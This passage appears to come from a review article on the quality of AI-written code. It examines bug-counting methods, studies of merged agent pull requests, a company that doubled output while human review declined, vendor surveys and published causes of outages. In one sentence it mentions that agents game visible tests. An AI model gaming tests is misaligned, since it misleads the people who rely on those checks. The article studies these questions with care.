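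All these projects are open source, so models may know their conventions from training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from companies, so an agent has to work out the conventions from the code itself. Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. Ten tasks are weak evidence about companies in general, but the result suggests that private code is no easier.

### Defect or preference?

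In the forum discussion, a user called 0xbadcafebee dismissed tasteful solves as a measure of programmers' egos, arguing that customers pay for software that works. The objection is fair for some reviews, such as those where a maintainer prefers shorter names or a different order of functions, because these changes don't affect how well the software works.

One of FrontierCode's tasks shows why the objection doesn't always hold. The maintainers of a C++ project want every warning to go through a new function called LOG_WARNING, which adds the word "warning" and prints the message. Some warnings have several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text, but the maintainers counted this as a blocker. If they later change the function to save warnings in a file, the first line will go into the file and the others will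 still appear on the screen.

The fault in Opus 4.8's version appears only if somebody makes that later change. One way to tell a defect from a preference is to ask whether a likely future change would make the two versions behave differently. It often would if the agent has copied a rule into a second place, but almost never if the versions differ only in a variable's name or an extra blank line. Formatting tools can correct many such minor differences automatically.

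Neither METR nor the benchmarks' creators followed rejected patches to see which ones caused trouble, so the evidence about which reasons for rejection matter most is only indirect. A patch that doesn't solve the problem or breaks other code is already causing trouble. A thoroughness failure is nearly as bad, because the second copy of the bug is still in the program and the maintainers may think it's fixed.

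Missing tests do no immediate harm, but they make later mistakes harder to notice. The agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions* did better when they could use the tests for earlier requests. Missing tests are therefore a better reason to reject an agent's patch than most style complaints.

The evidence is weaker for complicated code, which did little to explain agents' later failures in SlopCodeBench or in the experiments by Patel and colleagues. Those results concern agents, and a person who has to debug a 240-line function may still have good reason to care how it is written.

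A more direct test would start with working patches that maintainers rejected for style. Researchers could add each patch to one copy of its project and the maintainers' preferred version to another, then have programmers and agents make the same series of changes to both. If the copies with the rejected patches broke no more often and took no longer to change, maintainers could stop rejecting patches over style.

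## Bugs found after AI-written code is merged

Maintainers can approve a change without noticing that it contains a bug. Suppose the maintainers of "members" merge an agent's pause feature in March. In June, a club notices that people who come back from abroad can't open the door, and a programmer fixes the problem the same day. Git records both changes, but not that the second fixes a bug introduced by the first. To count the bugs an agent has caused, researchers have to reconstruct such links for thousands of changes, and all their methods produce some errors.

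### Four ways to count bugs

The easiest way to find bug fixes is to search commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix". This also turns up commits that don't fix bugs, such as "fix typo in the manual", and misses fixes described in other words, such as "people can open the door again". *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared its keyword search with separate judgments of 288 commits. Of the commits the search labeled as fixes, 91% were fixes, and it found 82% of all the fixes. The search is fairly accurate, but it doesn't show who caused each bug.

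For that, researchers mostly use SZZ, a method named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller:

1. Find the commits that fix a bug, usually with keywords.
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Use Git to look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines.
4. Count those earlier commits as bug-inducing changes.

SZZ works well when the mistake and the repair are on the same line. It fails in the earlier example where a programmer changed how "members" stores dates and broke the nightly backup. If somebody repairs the backup by rewriting its date comparison, SZZ traces the bug to the person who first wrote that comparison, even though it worked until the dates changed. SZZ also has no old line to look up when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check.

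*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used a version of SZZ that other researchers had tested against known cases. In that test, it found 67% of the commits that introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one. At those rates, for every 100 commits that introduced bugs, it would find 67 and wrongly flag about 105 others.

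So many false alarms can make a large difference look small. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 human changes cause a bug, and 150 of 1,000 agent changes do. If SZZ finds 67% of these and wrongly flags another 105 changes in each group, it will flag about 172 human changes and 205 agent changes. Researchers would then measure a difference of about 20%, when the agent's changes actually caused bugs 50% more often.

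A revert is a clearer sign of trouble, because somebody decided the project was better off without the change. But people also revert changes that work, for example because a release isn't ready for them, and they fix most bugs without reverting anything. Researchers usually find reverts by their commit messages, so they miss cases where a programmer rewrites a bad function without calling it a revert.

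Static-analysis tools such as SonarQube can flag problems that nobody has fixed yet. They scan the code without running it and report patterns that often cause problems, such as a function that is hard to follow. But the flagged code may be harmless, and without the club's rules, a tool can't detect that a returning member should be able to open the door.

### Bugs per change and total bugs

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 5% of them cause a bug. The team then starts using agents and merges 200 changes a month, of which 4% cause a bug. Each change is now less likely to cause a bug, but users run into 8 new bugs a month instead of 5.

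A maintainer deciding whether to merge a particular change needs the bug rate, but whoever answers users' complaints cares about the total. Whether 8 bugs are too many also depends on what the extra 100 changes do. Most clubs would probably accept three more bugs in exchange for twice as many useful features, but not if half the changes rewrite code that already worked.

The rate also depends on how an agent divides its work. A 500-line change has more room for mistakes than a 50-line one, so an agent that submits a few large changes can have more bugs per change than a programmer who submits many small ones, even if both make the same number of mistakes per line.

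### Agents compared with people

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of more than 900,000 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Several of the studies below use AIDev, so when they agree, it is partly because they cover the same code.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same Python projects and the same periods. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and used SZZ to calculate the share of pull requests in each part that had caused a bug. The share was slightly higher for people in all four parts.

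Only the difference in the last part was statistically significant (p = 0.021). With four comparisons, the chance of at least one result that strong by luck is about 8%. But all four differences are in the same direction, so luck is a less likely explanation for them together than for any one alone.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues call the difference negligible. They measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and the largest value was 0.068. If about a fifth of all pull requests caused a bug, that value would correspond to roughly 17% of agents' pull requests and 23% of people's, a difference many maintainers would care about. Because SZZ produces so many false alarms, the safest conclusion is that these agents' merged pull requests were probably not much worse than people's.

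The share for agents also fell over time, most clearly between the second and third parts. The researchers suggest that reviewers had got used to the agents or that the agents had improved. People may also have found fewer bugs in later pull requests because those had been in use for less time.

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal*, which found no extra maintenance per line, also measured how many of the 26,283 merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were too close to the human rate to distinguish. On this measure, the agents differ from each other more than most of them differ from people.

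These figures may be skewed by differences between the projects and by how Kraishan detected reverts. The human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents had also worked, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. Codex may have worked in less active projects. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file with a message about reverting something. Such a commit may undo somebody else's change, so a pull request that touches a frequently changed file is more likely to count as reverted. This makes the difference in projects more likely to matter, and it could also help explain why the human rate is so high. Khosravani and Mockus, who counted commits instead of pull requests, found human revert rates of only 0.9% to 1.6%.

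Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns such as a password written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line, all five agents had rates close to the human rate.

### What comes before a bug fix

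Khosravani and Mockus searched the histories of more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. For three agents, they compared AI commits with human commits in the same projects. OpenHands and Aider are open-source coding tools. The last column shows how often an agent's commit was the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it, relative to the agent's share of all commits in the project.

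| Agent | Commits with bug-fix keywords (AI / human) | Reverted commits (AI / human) | AI commits before human bug fixes, relative to their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.4% / 41.8% | 1.1% / 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 48.2% / 35.9% | 1.38% / 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 37.6% / 30.0% | 0.17% / 0.90% | 0.56 |

For example, if Claude Code wrote 30% of a project's commits, one would expect it to have made the last change before about 30% of the human bug fixes. A ratio of 0.33 means it did so before only about 10%.

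The keyword column mostly shows what people use the agents for. A commit by Claude Code that mentions a fix is usually a repair, and the bug may have been there for years. Khosravani and Mockus therefore conclude that developers give these agents more than their share of bug fixing. They also found that in 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code, the share of commits that fixed bugs went up, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The agent may have been fixing old bugs, or the projects may have had more new ones to fix.

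Khosravani and Mockus call the encouragingly low ratios in the last column their weakest evidence. Between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing from their data, so the commit that seems to come just before a fix often isn't the right one. When they compared their method with ordinary SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files, the two agreed in 99% of cases on whether an AI or a person was responsible. But ordinary SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the pairs to an AI, so a method that attributed every pair to a person would have agreed just as often.

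The ratio also leaves out every bug that an agent fixed. If a user notices that Claude Code has broken the door cards and tells it to repair them, the ratio counts neither the mistake nor the repair. How much this matters is unclear. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites one study that found that an agent usually makes the follow-up fixes to its own pull requests, and another that found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI created.

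The agent's share of all commits may also be the wrong baseline. Suppose Claude Code writes half of a project's commits, all in new files, while most users rely on the old ones. People would mostly fix bugs in the old files, where Claude Code has never worked, so its ratio would be close to zero even if its new code were terrible.

### Warnings in merged bug fixes

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes by agents were merged, and counted the new warnings. It concludes that agents' fixes "frequently introduce" quality issues.

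Only 190 of the 1,210 fixes, or 16%, added any problems. SonarQube classified 1,059 of the 1,190 new problems as code smells, which make code harder to maintain, and only 48 as bugs. The most common problem was the same text appearing in several places. One pull request by Cursor accounted for 233 of the problems, about a fifth of the total.

SonarQube rated 41 of the 48 bugs at its highest level of severity, so a few of the fixes probably caused real problems. But Cynthia and colleagues had no human fixes to compare with the agents' fixes. Programmers also repeat pieces of text and write complicated functions, and if 16% of their fixes add a warning too, the agents' rate is not unusual. The researchers did compare the agents with each other, and most of the differences disappeared once they accounted for the size of the changes.

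### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. Following projects over time can show what happens to a project as a whole, which comparing single changes can't. The study identified the projects by the settings file that Cursor users can add to a repository, and took the file's date as the date of adoption.

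Most active projects grow, and larger projects have more warnings, so a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading. He and colleagues therefore chose 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor, matching them by programming language and by the trend in their activity over the previous months. They then compared how much the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For instance, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the projects with Cursor and from 100 to 115 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30%, because 150 is about 30% more than 115.

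Using Cursor raised the number of SonarQube warnings by an estimated 30.3%. It also raised code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, by 41.6%, with no clear change in duplication. The projects added three to five times as much code in their first month with Cursor. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

In a second analysis, He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the codebase, and Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared. Projects with Cursor had more warnings because they had more code, and other projects that grew as fast would have had about as many. As in the earlier example of 5 bugs and 8, this doesn't contradict the studies that found little difference per change. Complexity, however, was still about 9% higher after the adjustment.

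The effects were stronger in projects where Cursor users wrote at least 80% of the commits, which supports the idea that Cursor caused them. But a team may adopt Cursor just as it starts an ambitious new version, and matching on past activity can't fully rule that out. Some of the projects without Cursor probably used other AI tools, which would make the effect look smaller. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. Warnings also aren't the same as bugs. More reassuringly, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) found no change in the number of architectural problems after Java projects adopted agents.

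### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller followed every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories over a year. Agents' lines lasted about as long as human ones, but at any given moment they were 49% more likely to be changed to fix a defect. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines consistently lasted longer.

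Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the researchers' methods by analyzing 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every method. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, people seemed to change Devin's lines sooner than human lines. That number fell to 3 when the researchers allowed for the fact that lines in the same project often change together. For example, someone tidying up a project might rewrite 5,000 of Devin's lines in one commit, and counting that one decision as 5,000 separate ones makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

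The researchers then repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that whether agents' code needed more repairs depended on how they identified repairs. Keyword rules agreed only moderately with human judgments about which commits were repairs (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as well as two people agree with each other. Studies that rely on keywords may therefore find differences that aren't there.

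Other problems affect nearly all of these studies, whatever method they use.

The most basic problem is that researchers often can't tell who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one dataset, but a search for its official account alone would have found only 28,154, or 3.3%. Copilot had left settings files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Researchers count any AI-written change without a visible trace as human. Suppose 5% of human changes and 7% of AI changes cause a bug, but 30% of the "human" group is really AI. The human rate would appear to be 5.6%, and the difference would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Hidden authorship can make agents and people look more alike than they are, but it can't by itself make agents look better than people when they are worse, unless the hidden AI changes differ from the visible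 ones.

People may also give agents easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that documentation, dependency updates and tests were among the agents' most common tasks. Documentation changes are unlikely to crash a program. Suppose agents and people are equally careful, and 1% of documentation changes and 10% of new features cause a bug. If documentation makes up half of the agents' changes and a fifth of people's, and the rest are new features, 5.5% of the agents' changes will cause a bug, compared with 8.2% of people's.

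It isn't clear that agents' tasks are easier overall, though. In AIDev, new features make up 43% of the agents' pull requests and 29% of the human ones. The mix also depends on whether researchers count pull requests or direct commits, since Devin's pull requests mostly add features but its direct commits mostly fix bugs. Comparing agents and people on the same type of task would help, but even two features can differ greatly in difficulty.

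Nearly all the studies also look only at merged code, after reviewers have removed the worst of it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate that maintainers merge about 85% of pull requests from people, 84% from Claude Code and only 43% from Devin. If the rejected changes were the faulty ones, an agent's merged code could be as good as a person's even if its average submission was much worse. These studies are therefore poor evidence for a team that wants to merge agents' code without reading it.

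Ninety days can be too short a period to catch bugs. For example, a fault in code that produces a yearly report may not appear until the following January. Bugs in new projects can also go unnoticed because few people use the software. Of the 28 projects Khosravani and Mockus examined, 19 had begun using OpenHands within a month of the project's start. An agent that works mainly on new projects will seem to cause few bugs until people begin to depend on the software.

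Finally, people now have more help from AI in finding bugs. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. AI played a part in 0.7% of the reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and it increasingly found the bugs itself by reading the source code. An increase in a project's bug reports may therefore mean that its code has become worse or that someone has asked an AI to look for old bugs.

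Many bug reports include a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that should make the bug appear. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated reproducers create extra work for maintainers, who rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. Bug counts that include unconfirmed reports will therefore be too high, and the error will grow as AI writes more of the reports. The study didn't measure whether AI-written code has more bugs.

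### What kinds of mistakes agents make

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies from January 2020 to June 2026. The bugs that came up most often were functional bugs, where a program runs but does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. These may not be the most common in practice, because researchers mostly find the kinds of bugs they test for. Tests easily detect a wrong answer or a crash, but a program that slowly uses up the computer's memory may pass.

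A substantial share of the bugs came from hallucination, where the model made something up. For example, an agent working on "members" might call a plausible-sounding function named "get_paused_members" that doesn't exist. These bugs are usually easy to notice because the program stops with an error when it reaches that line.

Tambon and colleagues, whose work Mazloomzadeh and colleagues summarize, sorted 333 bugs in code written by older AI models into ten types. The most common were misreading the request and overlooking unusual cases, and developers said these two were also the hardest to find and fix. For example, an agent might take "pause a membership" to mean that the member should receive no email at all, and leave paused members out of the invitation to the yearly meeting. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check that paused members receive no email, so they will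 pass despite the mistake.

Agents also have trouble when several programs have to fit together. *CrossSWE* (2026) is a benchmark whose tasks each require changes to more than one repository. When the researchers read the failed attempts and sorted them by main cause, the most common was that changes in different repositories didn't match. This accounted for 44% of the failures for the GPT model and 41% for Claude. If the club's website records a pause as the word "paused" and the program that prints door cards expects the number 2, each may still pass its own tests. Incomplete work was the second most common cause for Claude, at 29%.

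These are failed attempts at difficult tasks, and reviewers would have caught many of them. The bugs that remain after a merge probably include fewer obvious crashes and more mistakes that appear only under certain conditions. One example is calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, the bug SonarQube reported most often (23 times) in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Many languages reject such a call before the program starts, but in Python the call fails only when the line runs. If the line handles a rare error, the program may run for months before it crashes.

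### What a convincing study would need

Most of these problems would disappear if researchers randomly assigned a long list of real tasks to agents and programmers, and recorded who wrote every line. On average, the two groups would then have equally difficult work, in the same projects and in files of the same age. Maintainers should review each change without knowing who wrote it. The researchers would also have to track rejected and abandoned work, because an agent that failed at the difficult tasks could otherwise have a lower bug rate just because its merged code came from easier ones.

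The study would have to be large. If 5% of human tasks and 4% of agent tasks led to a bug, researchers would need about 6,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had. The study would need even more if the tasks came from only a few projects, because tasks in the same project aren't fully independent.

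Someone who knows the code should read the bug reports, or at least a large sample of them, and work out the cause of each bug, so that the result doesn't depend on keywords and SZZ. They should also record how serious each bug was, since one lost backup matters more than ten misplaced buttons. Researchers should count bugs per task instead of per change, because an agent may make one large change for a task that a person splits into six small ones.

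This design would measure the rate of bugs but not the total number, because the researchers would fix the number of tasks. To find out whether agents lead teams to produce more code and more bugs overall, they would have to randomly assign which teams may use agents, then let all the teams work as they like. He and colleagues came as close to this as they could with projects that had decided for themselves whether to use agents.

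Both experiments should run for at least a year after the last merge, but by then the agents they tested would be outdated. This has already happened with the AIDev pull requests, which date from 2025 or earlier and were written by agents far behind the current ones. To avoid the problem, the researchers would have to keep adding tasks for new models and report each model separately.

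## Output, review and failures in companies that rely on AI coding

Most studies of merged code cover open-source projects because their histories are public, while companies usually keep theirs private. Companies also have more at stake, because they can order hundreds of engineers to use AI and their customers notice when the software stops working.

### A company that set out to double its output

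In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal: within twelve months, they should use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each. The company sells an online customer support platform and put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records the company provided of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

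The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

The email itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over the following months. To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, the researchers again used difference-in-differences, this time comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. This is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

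A public target also tempts engineers to game it, as agents do with visible tests. They could double their number of pull requests by splitting every change in two. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests that added features roughly doubled, but He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished, and longer changes may just use more lines to do the same work.

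The gain also varied with the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the estimate for older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason. A company that depends on a twenty-year-old program should still expect less than a doubling in output.

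Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about $19 per pull request, which is less than the roughly $230 in salary per pull request for an engineer who earns $10,000 and opens 44 pull requests a month.

### Twice as much to review

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

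The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the human reviews were approvals with no comment, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives rough counts. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

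Carefully reviewed changes also remained slow to merge. Among merged pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise in volume. In 2026, they took more than 73 hours. Across all merged pull requests, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, but only because more changes skipped careful human review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer, although they needed no more rounds of corrections.

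*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,135 public repositories from organizations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about 4 comments per 1,000 lines on pull requests. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.4 on AI-written pull requests, or 36% of the early 2024 rate. On pull requests with no visible trace of AI, the rate fell to 46% of its early 2024 level, though some of these probably contained AI-written code too.

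People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, slightly more than in early 2024. The share was usually around 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but it showed no clear decline, and the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more contributors. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30% in some months of 2026. By then the group accounted for 15% of merged pull requests, up from 5%. The researchers defined the group by volume alone, so they can't say how much of its code AI wrote.

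Comments per line may have fallen because reviewers are spreading about the same amount of attention over far more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of their early-2024 level, total comments per contributor would have stayed about the same or risen by up to 30%. At the company that doubled its output, the typical reviewer also kept commenting on about three pull requests a month.

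### Why stable reverts don't prove stable quality

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that less careful review did not let many more bad changes through. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, a change that He and colleagues consider small.

They don't conclude that quality held up. The merge rate says little once the reviews themselves have become more lenient. They also give several reasons to be careful with reverts:

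- **Dilution.** Suppose a team merges 100 changes and reverts 2. If AI adds 100 small changes that nobody would ever want to undo, the share of reverts halves, but just as many bad changes reach the users.
- **Selection.** Developers may give AI the safer work, and the researchers had no control over how the company labeled changes as AI-written.
- **Scope.** Besides missing most bugs, a revert count leaves out outages and code that has become harder to maintain.

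The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind of change. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so developers were probably busier in those weeks. The check covers at most 14 days and misses repairs by colleagues.

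By April 2026, developers' use of AI had raised the number of bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. This could be a warning sign, but as with the open-source projects that adopted Claude Code, the bugs may have been old or new. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's list of reported bugs, which would have shown when each bug first appeared. The company itself could probably find out.

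### From written code to released software

After a merge, someone still has to test the whole program, decide what goes into the next version and publish it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of AI's effect remains after these steps. It combines the public work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code while a developer types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and then submit a pull request.

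Developers often try a new tool when they are about to get busy, which can make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier, when developers were less likely to be using AI. They then compared how much each developer's activity had changed from its earlier average, 21 to 30 weeks after the new user started. As a check, they applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging programs. Docker users made 23% more commits, while users of supervised agents made 109% more, so a burst of activity can explain only a small part of the AI result.

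| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

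The widely quoted figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases come from the last column, which adds up the separate effects, so they don't describe any one group of developers. The figure for releases covers only people who had recently published a release, a minority of the sample. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of Codex.

Much of the gain disappears between lines of code and files. Part of that may be wordiness, but wordiness can't explain why releases rise so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing and deciding what to publish. In their model, if one stage produces *A* times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

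growth = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If an earlier stage doubles its output (*A* = 2), the next stage produces 1.43 times as much as before. With an unlimited supply of code, the first term disappears, but the next stage still produces only 1.59 times as much. The exponent of −3 reflects how poorly extra code replaces human effort. For example, if ten new features for "members" arrive in an afternoon, the club's secretary still needs time to try each one.

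The researchers describe their model as highly stylized, and they chose its numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. Agents did better at the middle stages than the model predicts, probably because they also help to prepare commits and pull requests. If AI takes over more of the later work, the losses should shrink.

The study didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing or testing, so the evidence for a human bottleneck is indirect. Releases may also be a poor measure of output, since a team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year whether each contains two new features or ten.

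Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to see whether people used the extra software. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued a decline that began before agents became common.

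The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that most of the extra apps reach almost nobody. The number of apps that find an audience could still have grown, though. For example, 21% of 50,000 apps is 10,500, while 14% of 100,000 is 14,000. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

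### What the surveys asked

In 2026, several software vendors surveyed people in the industry about failures in production, the live systems that customers use. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on Undo's survey, and IT Brief UK reports on New Relic's. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) covers Lightrun's survey, and *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers LocalStack's. Qodo presents its own survey in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*.

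| Vendor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months |
| New Relic | Monitoring tools | Technology leaders | 82% had a production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident, and a quarter had a complete outage |
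| Lightrun | Tools for debugging live systems | 200 reliability and operations leaders in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |
| LocalStack | Environments for testing cloud software | Developers and managers | 54% encounter more bugs in AI-generated code |

Each of these vendors sells a product for the problem its survey found, so it has a reason to choose questions that produce large numbers, though the answers may still be true.

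The bigger problem is that the first three questions can't show whether AI code is riskier than human code. Whether a company has had at least one failure linked to AI code depends heavily on how much AI code it has. Suppose AI writes 30% of a company's changes, and the company has five incidents in six months. If AI's changes are exactly as risky as people's, the chance that at least one incident involves AI code is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which is about what Undo and New Relic found.

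"Linked to" is also vague. An engineer could use it for a crash that an agent's code caused, or for one in a program an agent had edited the week before. To show that AI made outages more common, a survey would have to ask how many outages the company had before and after adopting AI, and how many changes it released in each period. Comparing it with similar companies that use less AI would also help, because outages can rise for other reasons.

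Lightrun's 43% is hard to interpret without a figure for human code, which also needs debugging. LocalStack asked respondents for a comparison, which is more informative, but they may notice more bugs in AI-generated code because their teams have more of it. In the same survey, 65% said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before adopting AI.

The surveys are better evidence about how people work. In Undo's survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The leaders also said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In New Relic's survey, nearly 62% said their teams often trusted AI-generated code enough to release it without checking it line by line. These answers are consistent with what happened at the company that doubled its output, where changes increasingly reached customers without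 human review.

### Outages with a published cause

We learn more from a failure when the company explains what went wrong. On 13 November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of the day, and Teams failed for businesses around the world. The same afternoon, the US aviation authority stopped all departures for more than four hours. Banks and an airline had trouble over the next few days, and many people suspected AI was the cause.

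*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a July fix for its gateway servers, which handle requests before they reach services such as Outlook. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a particular kind of load, and it was in use worldwide for more than three months before the bug caused trouble. Microsoft says that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, report that newly installed fiber-optic cable caused the halt in air traffic.

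Even a study that looked for reverts or repairs for 90 days after Microsoft's July fix would have counted it as a success.

It would also be wrong to blame AI for the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service. According to *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), the published cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when several processes act in an unlucky order. Software had such faults long before language models. This one occurred in the automation that manages internet addresses, and it erased the address of a database service that many other services needed.

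AI may have contributed less directly to some of the November outages by finding security flaws that teams then rushed to fix. Banks and the US National Security Agency reportedly blamed such rushed fixes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also describes teams hurrying to repair flaws found by AI and sometimes breaking their systems. Even if people wrote every fix, the urgency left teams less time to test each change.

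These cases can't show how often AI-written code causes outages. Companies don't always publish a cause, and when they do, they may not say who or what wrote the faulty lines. If they reported this for every serious incident, along with who reviewed the change, outsiders could at least compare AI's share of incidents with its share of changes.

### Is review a bottleneck or a safeguard?

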